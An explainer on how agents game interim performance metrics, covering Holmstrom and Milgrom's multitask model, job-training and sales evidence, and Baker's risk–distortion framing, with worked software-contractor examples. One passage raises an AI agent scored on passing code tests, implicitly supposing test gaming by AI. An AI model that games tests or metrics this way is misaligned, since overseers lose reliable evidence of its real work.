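# Gaming of interim performance metrics when final outcomes are delayed or unmeasurable

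## Why are agents judged before the results are in?

Gaming an interim metric means raising an early measure of performance in ways that do not improve the outcome it stands in for, or that make it worse. In the economics of incentives, a principal wants something done and judges the agent who does it. The principal and agent may be an employer and a worker, a client and a lawyer, a board and its chief executive, a government department and the local offices that run its programmes, or, more recently, a company and its AI system. The principal cares about a final outcome, such as a patient being in good health ten years later. Because that outcome may come late or never be measured, the principal judges the agent by an interim metric that can be counted early, such as the number of patients who went home within a week.

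A principal who could watch the agent all day would have little need of a metric. Usually the agent's effort is hidden, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced it to actions that people take in private and that change the odds of good and bad outcomes. Insurance is the textbook case: a householder with a burglary policy has less reason to lock the door, and the insurer cannot see the lock. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, lays out the standard version, in which the principal cannot observe the agent's action, or could not prove it in court, and so pays on an imprecise measure. In its barest form the measure is

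x = e + ε

where e is the agent's effort and ε is luck. The principal sees only the sum. "Effort" here covers any choice the agent makes out of sight; Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, warns against taking the word literally.

Even in this simple case, paying on x makes the agent's pay depend partly on luck, and agents who dislike risk want compensation for that. Still, x is at least what the principal wants, and it is known by the time the agent is paid, whereas in many jobs neither is true.

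### Four obstacles to judging on the outcome

A principal may be unable to judge an agent on the final outcome for four different reasons, which arguments about targets tend to treat as one.

Agents may be judged early because the outcome takes years to appear. The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) paid for the training of disadvantaged people through more than 600 local centres, to raise their earnings over the rest of their working lives. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, point out that early results from such a programme can show a loss when the long-term effect is a gain. A good course may lead a trainee to more schooling, which lowers earnings this year and raises them for decades after. By contrast, Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, observe that a company's board can learn something about a chief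 executive's decisions before the profits arrive, because the share price already reflects the profits that investors expect from them. There is no such market price for a trainee's future earnings.

Other outcomes can't be measured well at any date, so waiting doesn't help. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teaching, where standardised exams test narrowly defined basic skills but mostly miss curiosity and creative thinking. Job training has a subtler version of this problem. A centre's effect on a trainee is the difference between what that person earns and what they would have earned without the course, and nobody ever observes the second figure. Researchers can estimate the average difference for a large group by admitting some applicants at random and turning others away. Doing this for JTPA at 16 centres took seven years and, by one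 estimate that Courty and Marschke cite, cost over $21 million.

Some outcomes also can't be credited to one agent, even when they arrive promptly and are measured exactly. If six people produce a joint result and the principal sees only the total, the principal can't tell who is slacking, so each person has some reason to rely on the others' effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this moral hazard in teams.

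Other outcomes are visible to both sides but cannot be written into a contract. The Academy's example is a researcher hired to develop a new technology. Nobody can specify the invention beforehand. Afterwards the two parties may privately agree that it is poor, but neither could prove its quality to a judge. Hart approached this problem by asking who should own the invention and who should hold the right to decide, rather than by looking for a better metric.

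Real jobs combine these obstacles. A primary teacher's effect on a pupil's adult life is decades away, can be only partly measured, is mixed with the effects of a dozen other teachers, and could not sensibly be written into an employment contract. It still matters which obstacle is causing the problem, because a remedy for one does not fix the others. Deferring part of the pay helps when the outcome is late, but it doesn't help identify each person's contribution in the team of six.

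### Why principals judge early anyway

Principals have to pay salaries, decide whether to renew contracts and fill vacancies before the final results are known. A principal who waits ten years for proof corrects nothing in the meantime. Heckman and colleagues give several decent reasons why public programme officials settle for short-term outcomes. Feedback that arrives years after a decision is of little use to the manager who made it. Even when a programme works quickly, estimating its effect properly takes years, because someone has to assemble a comparison group and clean the data. People also argue about such estimates, over the statistical methods or the politics of assigning needy people by lottery. The estimates are expensive too, whereas a clerk can compute a job-placement rate from records the office already keeps.

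The US Department of Labor judged JTPA centres largely on the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their files. A centre that beat its standard could win as much as 20 to 30 percent on top of its regular budget. Courty and Marschke describe the choice of measure as a trade-off between timeliness and accuracy. They add that short-term measures are especially easy to manipulate, so a principal who wants results quickly gives up some accuracy and also risks more manipulation.

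Holmström argues that when valuable information arrives late, the best contract makes pay depend on it, and he thinks companies in the 1990s were clearly wrong to let executives sell their stock options so quickly. The practical issue is how much should depend on the early number in the meantime. An agent on a fixed salary may want a good early number just as badly as one who would earn a bonus for it, because the next employer will look at it.

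### What gaming looks like

The mildest kind of gaming is effort diversion, in which people work honestly but move effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, observed this in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. They offered workers a bonus for quantity, worth about 40 percent of base salary, and hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it. Management's own inspections were light and did not identify the worker. Under the bonus, output rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate rose by 72.4 percent.

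That result needs some care. The extra clocks were real clocks, and whether the factories lost by the exchange depends on how rare defects were to begin with and what each one cost; the researchers did not study profit. Nor did everyone respond alike. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in the published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, report that the loss of quality was statistically significant only among workers on a flat base wage, who had the most slack to take up. Earlier studies had found weak trade-offs or none. The team's explanation is that in most of those settings the bosses could see the quality too, and the workers knew it. If that is right, diversion depends on what the principal cannot see as well as on the bonus. (Why paying for one task should pull effort from another at all is something economists have modelled formally.)

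An agent who cream-skims does the same work but picks people who will score well instead of those who would gain most. A JTPA centre had a reason to do this, because an applicant who was going to find a job anyway counted as a success. This was the most common complaint from the programme's critics. Yet Heckman and colleagues used the experimental data to estimate the effect of such selection and found that it would cause little inefficiency. Assuming that training left people's earnings rank unchanged, women in the bottom fifth of earners gained nothing over 18 months, and the gain was roughly constant from there up to the 90th percentile. If most people gain about the same, choosing the likely successes among them wastes little. It may still be unfair, and the Act did tell centres to serve those most in need.

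Agents can also choose when to report results. JTPA staff had some freedom over when to close a trainee's file, up to 90 days after the last service. Courty and Marschke show that staff closed the file on the last day of training if the trainee had a job by then. If the trainee found a job a few weeks later, staff closed the file on the day the job started, and if the trainee found nothing, they kept it open until the 90 days ran out. If staff had been required to report on the last day of training, reported employment rates would have been about 20 percent lower.

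What centres did at the end of the financial year is hard to explain as patience with trainees who needed a few more weeks. Centres that were comfortably above their target, or hopelessly below it, ended the enrolment of their unemployed trainees before the year closed, when those failures could no longer affect whether they won the award. Centres in between kept them enrolled longer. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that this practice was more than bookkeeping and hurt the programme's real goal. The centres that manipulated the timing most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, which Courty and Marschke attributed to the staff time spent monitoring files.

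The same habit costs private firms money. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) found that salespeople at a large software vendor, where commission rates rose with sales, cut prices to close deals in whichever quarter paid them the most. This cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of revenue.

Falsification corrupts the record itself. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated from Chicago test data that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms every year, and that the rate moved sharply with fairly small changes in incentives. Effort diversion is harder to police than falsification. Altering a pupil's answers is an offence that an investigator can prove, whereas the factory workers in Fujian broke no rule and did more of exactly what the bonus rewarded.

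### Bad metrics that nobody has gamed

A metric can mislead even when the agent does nothing to game it. It may be noisy. JTPA trainees moved in and out of work so often that their employment status on any one day was partly chance. Noise produces errors in both directions, and the principal can reduce it by averaging over more people or more weeks. Averaging does not reduce distortion, the mismatch between what raises the metric and what raises the final outcome, so even an exact count can be badly distorted. The two can interact, because the centre could benefit from choosing the day of measurement only if trainees' status changed from week to week.

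A metric may also have been unrelated to the outcome from the start, before anyone had a reason to game it. *A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, proposes telling this apart from gaming by comparing the correlation between the measure and the true goal before and after rewards depend on the measure. If the correlation was low all along, the principal chose a bad metric, but if it falls once rewards are attached, agents are gaming the metric. The published version, *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), reports evidence of distortion in a public-sector organisation. According to Campbell's law, such decay is the general rule.

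Holmström recounts that selling extra products to existing customers had been a growing and highly profitable business at the American bank Wells Fargo, so the number of new accounts was once a reasonable guide to a branch's worth. The metric became unreliable after the bank tightened its sales goals and measured branch managers daily, because some of them opened accounts that customers had never asked for. The empty accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but the penalties came to $185 million, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation far larger.

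### A contractor with two jobs

For example, a company might hire a contractor to add features to a software system and to maintain it by untangling old code, replacing ageing components and documenting how things work. The company counts the new features each quarter, but it can't see good maintenance that soon. Neglect shows up years later, when a small change takes a month and nobody knows why. Holmstrom and Milgrom described a similar case in 1991, in which a factory worker both runs and cares for a machine, and being paid by the piece leads the worker to neglect the machine.

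This contractor can use every form of gaming. Skipping maintenance to ship more features is effort diversion, and taking the easy feature requests first is cream-skimming. Holding a finished feature back until January shifts a result in time, and marking a broken feature as done is falsification. The company may still be right to keep counting, because without the count the contractor might ship very little and might not maintain the system either.

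The existence of gaming is therefore a weaker argument against using an interim metric than people often suppose. The harder question is when judging on the metric leaves the final outcome worse than not judging on it at all. If the contractor is an AI agent scored on whether its code passes a set of tests, a further question is whether the answer still holds for a worker that draws no salary and may not be averse to effort or risk in the way the theory assumes.

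## Why does paying for a measured task draw effort from an unmeasured one?

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a contractor neglects maintenance to ship features because time spent on features makes maintenance more of a burden, and only the features bring in extra money. The contractor need not be lazy or dishonest. When the principal can measure one task and not the other, the best bonus rate for the measured task can be zero or even negative, even if the principal values that task and can measure it without error.

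### Efforts, costs and pay

Take an agent with two tasks, who decides once how much effort to put into each. Write t₁ for the effort on one task and t₂ for the effort on the other. Together they cost the agent C(t₁, t₂), a sum of money that stands for fatigue, boredom and lost evenings, and they are worth B(t₁, t₂) to the principal. Each task has its own noisy signal, of the same form as the measure in the one-task case:

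xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ

The noise εᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σᵢ². If nobody can measure a task at all, its noise has infinite variance. The principal pays a wage that rises in a straight line with the signals:

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Here β is a fixed salary and α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates.

Holmstrom and Milgrom choose a utility function under which the agent values an uncertain wage at its average minus a risk premium. The premium is half the variance of the wage multiplied by r, the agent's aversion to risk. When the two noises are independent, the premium is ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²), so doubling a bonus rate quadruples the part of the premium that comes from that bonus.

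Now add up what the two parties get. The wage leaves one pocket and enters the other, so it cancels, and the joint surplus is

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

The salary β drops out because it only divides the surplus between the two sides. They can therefore choose the bonus rates that maximize the total and then negotiate β.

The agent, though, does not maximise the joint surplus. The agent looks at the bonus rates and raises each effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

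αᵢ = Cᵢ(t₁, t₂)

where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on task i. This rule holds whenever the agent does some of both tasks, and it is where effort diversion comes from, because the marginal cost of one task can depend on how much of the other the agent is doing. Economists write C₁₂ for the amount by which one more unit of t₁ raises the marginal cost of t₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes in the agent's costs: doing more of one makes the other harder to face. If C₁₂ is negative they are complements.

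The model assumes a linear contract and an agent who chooses effort only once. Real contracts need not be linear, and real agents adjust their effort over time, but Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that the two simplifications offset each other exactly. An agent who adjusts effort continuously while watching the results come in should still get a linear contract, and will then work at a steady rate. Holmström illustrates this with a salesperson. A lump sum for reaching a monthly target gives the salesperson a reason to shift sales from one month to another, much as the job-training centres had reason to shift the timing of their results, whereas under a constant commission the next sale always earns the same.

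### The best bonus when one task goes unmeasured

Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2. A bonus for task 2 would be based on pure noise and would only add risk, so α₂ is zero, and the agent chooses effort so that C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = 0. The agent still does some of task 2, stopping when more would become unpleasant.

If α₁ rises slightly, the agent does more of task 1, which changes the marginal cost of task 2. The agent then adjusts t₂ until that marginal cost returns to zero. Each extra unit of t₁ therefore changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 2 rises as the agent does more of it. When the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of units of unmeasured work lost for each unit of measured work gained.

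One more unit of t₁ then has three effects on the joint surplus. It adds B₁, the marginal value of the measured task. It costs the agent α₁, by the agent's own rule. And it loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, the marginal value of the unmeasured task times the exchange rate. (The agent saves nothing by doing less of task 2, since its marginal cost was zero.) Raising the bonus rate by one unit raises t₁ by 1/D, where D = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and raises the risk premium by rσ₁²α₁. At the best rate the gain equals the added risk:

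(B₁ − α₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / D = rσ₁²α₁

Solving for α₁ gives the equation that Holmstrom and Milgrom number (7):

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The denominator reflects the older theory of pay and risk. It grows when the agent fears risk more, when the measure is noisier, or when the agent responds less to money, and in each case the bonus should be weaker. If the measure has no noise or the agent does not mind risk, the denominator is 1 and does not affect the bonus.

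The second task adds the numerator, so the principal should start with the value of the measured work and subtract the value of whatever that work displaces. Measuring x₁ more accurately doesn't help with this, because σ₁² isn't in the numerator. The principal needs to know about the agent as well as the value of the two tasks, because C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe the agent. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, found that the best choice of what to measure also depends on the agent, since the best performance measure is weighted towards the tasks the agent finds easy.

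Holmström explains in his lecture why the best bonus rate is always below the full value of the measured work when measured and unmeasured work are substitutes. If the rate equals that value, the effort behind the agent's last unit of measured work exactly offsets what the unit is worth. Giving up that unit loses nothing, and the unmeasured work that replaces it has some value, so the principal gains by lowering the rate at least a little.

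The numerator can also be negative, when B₁ is smaller than B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. The principal would then do best to charge the agent for each unit of useful, perfectly measured work. Such contracts are rare, partly because the agent could hide some output. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if agents can freely lower their own count, the best the principal can do in such cases is pay no bonus.

### The software contractor in numbers

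Let t₁ be the contractor's effort on features, which the company now counts without error, and t₂ the effort on maintenance, which it cannot see. A unit of effort on features is worth 1 to the company and a unit on maintenance is worth 3, so

B = t₁ + 3t₂

and the contractor's private cost is

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the contractor does. The term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½. The last term represents the contractor's initial enjoyment of the work. The first hours are interesting, and a decent programmer would put them in for the flat fee. Total cost can therefore be negative, meaning the satisfaction outweighs the trouble.

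On a flat fee both marginal costs must be zero:

t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 and t₂ + ½t₁ = 6

The solution is 4 units of each. The company gets 4 + 12 = 16 and the contractor's cost is −24, so the joint surplus is 16 − (−24) = 40.

The company now offers a bonus rate of 1, equal to the value of a unit of feature work. This would be the ideal contract if there were only one task and no noise. Here, the bonus changes the first condition to t₁ + ½t₂ = 7 and leaves the second unchanged, so t₁ rises to 5.33, t₂ falls to 3.33, and the company receives less value overall.

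| Bonus rate on features | Feature effort | Maintenance effort | Value to the company | Contractor's private cost | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 3.33 | 4.33 | 16.33 | −23.83 | 40.17 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | −24.00 | 40.00 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 3.33 | 15.33 | −23.33 | 38.67 |

The bonus reduced the joint surplus by 1.33, half through lost value and half through extra strain on the contractor. But total effort rose from 8 units to 8.67 and the feature count rose by a third, so a manager who saw only those increases would think the scheme a success.

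Equation (7) gives the best rate as (1 − 3 × ½)/1 = −½, the top row of the table. This rate raises the surplus by only 0.17 over the flat fee, so a company loses very little by ruling out negative bonuses. If the company could measure maintenance as exactly as features, it would pay 1 per unit of features and 3 per unit of maintenance. The contractor would then supply 3.33 units of features and 7.33 of maintenance, and the surplus would be 44.67, far more than any bonus on features alone could produce.

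The advice reverses if work on one task makes the other easier, perhaps because a contractor who has just untangled a module knows where a new feature should go. The cross term then becomes −½t₁t₂. On a flat fee, the contractor now does 12 units of each task, for a value of 48 and a surplus of 120. (These levels are higher because each task now makes the other easier, so only the changes within this case matter.) A bonus rate of 1 on features raises feature effort to 13.33 and maintenance to 12.67. Value rises to 51.33 and surplus to 122.67. Equation (7) now gives a recommended rate of 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, well above what a feature is worth, because the bonus also increases maintenance.

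The company might find it hard to tell which of the two cases it is in, because the feature count rises in both and nobody can see the maintenance.

### When the best bonus is none at all

Under the cost function above, a bonus draws some effort away from maintenance. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which the agent can spend attention on either task with equal ease, so the agent's cost depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). They assume that the agent will willingly work up to some total t̄, where the cost is lowest, and needs an incentive only to work more than that.

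Holmström and Milgrom (1991) give the example of a builder who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work is on time (t₁) but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice (t₂). Both matter, but if t₂ is zero, the job's value to the homeowner, B(t₁, 0), is also zero, however punctual the builder is. Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract is then a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk.

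The proof compares the three possible kinds of contract. On a fixed wage, the builder works t̄ hours and does not care how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for the best division. The surplus is then B − C(t̄), where B is evaluated at that division and is positive.

If the homeowner pays any bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more by hurrying but nothing for taking care, though an hour of either is equally burdensome. The builder therefore spends every hour hurrying, and t₂ and B both fall to zero. That leaves only the builder's cost, which is at least C(t̄), and a risk premium if the builder is risk-averse, so the surplus is smaller than under the fixed wage.

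If the homeowner sets a negative bonus, the builder spends all t̄ hours on care. The homeowner could ask for the same division of hours under the fixed wage without exposing the builder to any risk. A negative bonus therefore does no better than the fixed wage, which completes the proof.

The builder's attitude to risk plays almost no part in this. Earlier theory explained weak bonuses as insurance for an agent who dislikes risk, but in Proposition 1 a fixed wage is best even if the clock is perfectly accurate and the builder doesn't mind risk.

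Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant for homeowners. Commercial construction contracts often do include one. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality because the work is more standardised. They also mention that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline, and the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

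Care collapses completely at the first penny of bonus because attention is assumed to move freely between the tasks. In the software example, where it moves less freely, a bonus of 1 reduced maintenance by a sixth. The result also changes if the principal can measure care, even roughly. Holmström notes that if attention moves freely, the principal can then pay for both tasks at equal rates, so the agent is again indifferent between them and will divide the time as the principal likes. But because the measure of care is noisy, both rates have to be low, including the rate on the task that the principal measures perfectly.

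### When the unmeasured task is the later value of an asset

Proposition 2 comes closer to the problem of delayed outcomes. The agent uses an asset, such as a machine, a shop or a body of code, to produce output now, and also maintains it. Only current output is measured, because maintenance shows up only in the asset's later value, and assets are so hard to value that accountants mostly write them down on a fixed schedule. That later value goes to the asset's owner, which is the firm if the agent is an employee, or the agent if the agent is an independent contractor in the strict sense.

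Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that upkeep and output are both important. More exactly, a worker who puts in the willing t̄ hours and splits them as the firm prefers must create at least as much surplus as the firm could get from either task alone. It then follows that

- an employee should receive a fixed wage;
- a contractor who owns the asset should receive a positive bonus on output, whenever contracting is the better arrangement;
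- employment becomes the better arrangement as the agent grows more averse to risk, as the measure of output grows noisier, or as the asset's later value becomes less predictable.

The same reasoning applies to the employee as to the builder, so any bonus on output takes all attention away from the firm's asset. A contractor who owns the machine and earns little from its output will run it gently and spend a lot of effort caring for it, so the firm has to pay well for output to get any. If there is no noise in either measured output or the asset's value, a contractor who receives the full value of the output and keeps the asset bears all the consequences of their choices, and the result is the best possible. With noise, the contractor bears risk on both, and the surplus from contracting falls without limit as those risks grow. An employee on a fixed wage bears neither risk, so employment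 is better once the risks are large enough.

The same feature bonus can therefore be harmful or necessary, depending on who owns the code. If the company owns it, a strong bonus leads the contractor to let the code deteriorate. If the contractor owns it and licenses it to the company, neglecting the code reduces the contractor's own future income, so a strong bonus is needed to keep the contractor from spending too much time tidying it.

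Holmstrom and Milgrom add that they get a bonus of exactly zero for the employee by assuming that attention moves freely between tasks. With a general quadratic cost, like the one in the software example, an employee's bonus may differ from zero, but it is always smaller than a contractor's.

### Sales forces and fast food

The 1991 paper has no data of its own and relies on other researchers' studies of how firms organise selling, above all work by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on makers of electronic components. These firms employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. Anderson's *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985) covers 13 manufacturers and 159 American sales districts. Its main finding is that the harder a salesperson's performance was to evaluate, the more likely the firm was to use an employee and to rely on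 supervision instead of commission. Employees were also more common where non-selling work, such as promoting a new product, mattered more. Holmström adds that the independent representatives earned only commission and could sell other manufacturers' goods, while the employees earned fixed wages and could not.

This fits Proposition 2 well if the asset is customers' goodwill, but it also fits other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that the firm uses employees because it can forbid them to sell rival products. Anderson tested transaction cost theory, which explains what firms do in-house by the trouble of dealing through a market, and concluded that the data generally supported it. Holmstrom and Milgrom would reply that the difficulty of measuring sales was statistically significant, while specific training and most of the theory's other variables were not. However, Anderson's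 model also included difficulty of measurement.

Their other case is fast food. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise much alike. According to the theory, the franchisee owns the future value of the business and needs a strong incentive to sell today, but the same incentive would lead the salaried manager to neglect that future value.

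The wider evidence on franchising gives less support to Proposition 2. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, reviewed the studies of when firms own their outlets. If risk favours employment, as the proposition implies, firms should own more outlets where business is riskier. Five of the seven studies they list on this question found the reverse, and the other two results were not statistically significant. One of the five is Anderson and Schmittlein's own study, which measured risk by errors in sales forecasts, though its result was not significant either.

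This may be less damaging than it looks, because data on the risk of a single outlet hardly exist and researchers used stand-ins such as the variation in sales across a whole sector. Lafontaine and Slade also suggest that the causation may run the other way, since independent owners respond more to local conditions, which makes their sales vary more. Alternatively, people who do not mind risk may choose both the riskier markets and the steeper contracts. Variation in sales is also different from difficulty in judging a salesperson's work, and the evidence on that difficulty agrees with the theory. Still, the part of Proposition 2 that concerns risk has little support.

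Franchising can also be explained with only one task for each party. The franchisee runs the restaurant, the chain builds the brand, and each needs a share of the proceeds to keep working at it. The studies in the review mostly support this explanation, since chains own more of their outlets where the brand matters more and fewer where the local operator's effort matters more. All of this evidence shows which contracts firms sign, but doesn't show anyone moving effort from one task to another. That firms chose those contracts to avoid such diversion is an inference from the theory. The inspectors who secretly checked clocks in Fujian came much closer to observing diversion directly.

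### What happens when a premise fails

The argument against the bonus assumes that the tasks compete for the agent's effort, that the unmeasured task is valuable enough, and that the agent would do some work without a bonus. People who cite the model to argue against targets often mention only the first assumption.

The bonus diverts effort from maintenance only if the two tasks compete. If C₁₂ is zero, the bonus leaves maintenance unchanged, and the company should pay the full value of a feature, less an allowance for risk. If the tasks are complements, it should pay more. Neither proposition holds in these cases, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that the attention model behind them excludes complements by construction. Whether the tasks compete depends on the agent's cost, not the principal's benefit. Good maintenance may make every feature more valuable to the customer, but that doesn't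 prevent diversion unless it also makes features easier for the contractor to write. If it makes them easier only after three years, a contractor on a one-year contract will not benefit.

A bonus can still be worth paying when the tasks compete for effort. In the software example, feature work is worth 1 per unit and maintenance 3, so the bonus lowers the company's value only if each unit of feature work displaces more than a third of a unit of maintenance. With a cross term of 0.2 instead of 0.5, a bonus still draws effort away from maintenance, but the recommended rate from equation (7) is positive, at 0.4.

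The value of the unmeasured task affects the best bonus rate through the same comparison. If the cross term stays at ½ but maintenance is worth 1, no more than features, the best rate becomes ½. That raises the joint surplus only from 32 to 32.17, about as small a gain as the negative bonus gave earlier. Proposition 1 assumes the extreme case in which the job is worth nothing without care. If a hurried, careless job were still worth a fair amount, the homeowner might reasonably pay for speed and accept the carelessness. Likewise, in Proposition 2, a firm that plans to scrap the machine next year loses little by paying its operator by the piece.

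This result depends heavily on a premise that gets little attention, which is that the contractor will do some work without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that models with one task usually assume the agent won't, and that the assumption is harmless there because it does not change the best contract. With several tasks, it does change the best contract. If we remove the term −6(t₁ + t₂) from the contractor's cost, every hour is a burden from the start, but the tasks compete as much as before and maintenance is just as valuable. On a flat fee the contractor now does nothing, so value and surplus are both zero. A bonus rate of 1 brings 1 unit of feature work and no maintenance, for a surplus of ½. That is a poor result, but it is better than the flat fee because there was no maintenance to lose.

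So a fixed wage works in this theory because the agent is willing to work for other reasons, such as professional pride or interest, and the principal benefits only to the extent of that willingness. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that an agent who is indifferent between two ways of dividing the time will follow the principal's wishes. A salaried teacher may well do so, but one who prefers long discussions to grammar drills may divide the hours according to that preference instead.

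Although the discussion covers assets, the model is static. The agent chooses once, and a late outcome is one that nobody can measure when the agent is paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and acknowledge that they stretch it. Work on agents who can change tasks as they learn is recent. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) studies an investor who sees whether an entrepreneur succeeds but not what the entrepreneur is working on. Its author believes it is the first dynamic version of the 1991 problem.

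The model is also hard to test in its general form. Lafontaine and Slade observe that with several tasks, theory predicts which way a change in circumstances should move the contract only in special cases. Equation (7) shows why, since its sign depends on C₁₂, which is part of the agent's private costs and does not appear in a principal's accounts.

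## What makes one interim metric distort more than another?

The company in the software example counted features without error, but paying for them still lowered the joint surplus, so accuracy isn't all that matters in a metric. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their risk and distortion, and treats many incentive design problems as trade-offs between the two. Risk comes from noise in the metric, while distortion is large when the efforts that raise the metric most are not the ones that raise the final outcome most.

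### The angle between the metric and the goal

Feltham and Xie analysed this in a simple model in 1994, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives a compact version. Write a₁ for effort on features and a₂ for effort on maintenance. The value to the principal and the metric are

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + ε

Each f is the amount a unit of effort on a task adds to the final outcome, and each g is the amount it adds to the metric. Effort's total contributions to the two are written f·a and g·a, where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add them up". The agent's cost of effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so working more on one task does not raise the cost of extra work on the other. The wage is a salary plus α times the metric.

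Leave the noise aside for now. The agent raises each effort until its marginal cost, aᵢ, equals what it earns, αgᵢ. The metric therefore fixes the proportions in which the agent works, and the principal can choose only how much of that mixture to buy. The joint surplus is

f·a − ½a·a = α(f·g) − ½α²(g·g)

which is largest when the bonus rate is

α = f·g / (g·g)

and then comes to ½(f·g)²/(g·g). If the principal could pay on value itself, g would equal f and the surplus would be ½f·f. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the attainable surplus that the metric reaches:

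(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as two arrows from the same point.

As before, let a unit of feature work be worth 1 and a unit of maintenance 3, so f = (1, 3). The company might count features, all finished tickets (features or repairs on its job list), or lines of code, which grow with new features and shrink when someone tidies the code.

| Metric | g | Angle to f | Best bonus rate | Feature effort | Maintenance effort | Joint surplus | Share of attainable |
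|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 0) | 72° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Finished tickets | (1, 1) | 27° | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Lines of code | (3, −1) | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Value itself | (1, 3) | 0° | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 100% |

The ticket count gives maintenance a third of the weight it should have, relative to features, and still reaches 80 percent. Lines of code are useless at any bonus rate, because the contractor would add features and make the code messier in exactly offsetting amounts. The units don't matter. If the company counted each ticket as ten points, the best rate would fall to a tenth and nothing else would change. For arrows of a given length, though, the best rate shrinks as the angle widens, so the bonus for a badly aligned metric should be weak even if the agent does not mind risk.

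Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner did best by paying no bonus, whereas here even the feature count earns a bonus. The results differ because this agent does no unpaid work, so there is no voluntary maintenance for a bonus to displace.

### A precise metric against a faithful one

If the agent dislikes risk, noise in the metric lowers the best bonus rate to f·g/(g·g + rσ²), with r and σ² as before. Budde shows that the surplus then splits into three factors:

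surplus = ½f·f × cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/(g·g))

The factors are the best possible surplus, the loss from distortion and the loss from risk.

Suppose the company could base pay on a faithful but noisy measure of value, with g = (1, 3). The surplus would be 50/(10 + rσ²), which is 5 with no noise and falls to 4, the same as for the exact ticket count, when rσ² reaches 2.5. Above 2.5, the company does better with the ticket count, even though it is distorted. The faithful measure does worse than the feature count only when rσ² exceeds 90.

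Principals often face this trade-off when choosing between early and late measures. The value of a contractor's code may be clear after five years, but by then other programmers have changed it and the market has moved, so the late measure also reflects a lot of luck. That noise alone can make an early, distorted metric the right choice, but only if the agent dislikes risk. If the agent's risk aversion, r, is zero, the faithful measure is better however noisy it is.

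The angle formula also depends on the simple cost function, in which tasks don't interact. Budde discusses Schnedler's objection that when tasks do interact, a faithful metric need not beat a distorted one of equal precision. In his example, only one of two tasks has any value, but the metric counts both equally. Under the cosine rule, that metric would achieve half the attainable surplus. It actually achieves three quarters, because each task makes the other easier and so even the ideal plan includes some of the worthless one. If the agent is risk-averse enough, the principal prefers this distorted metric to a perfectly faithful one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The effort that the metric produces has to align with the effort that the principal would choose.

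### What a surrogate has to do

A principal rarely knows f or g. More often, the principal has old records in which the metric and the outcome rose together. Medical statisticians have spent decades studying whether such records are enough to justify judging a treatment by a surrogate, such as tumour size, when the outcome of interest is survival.

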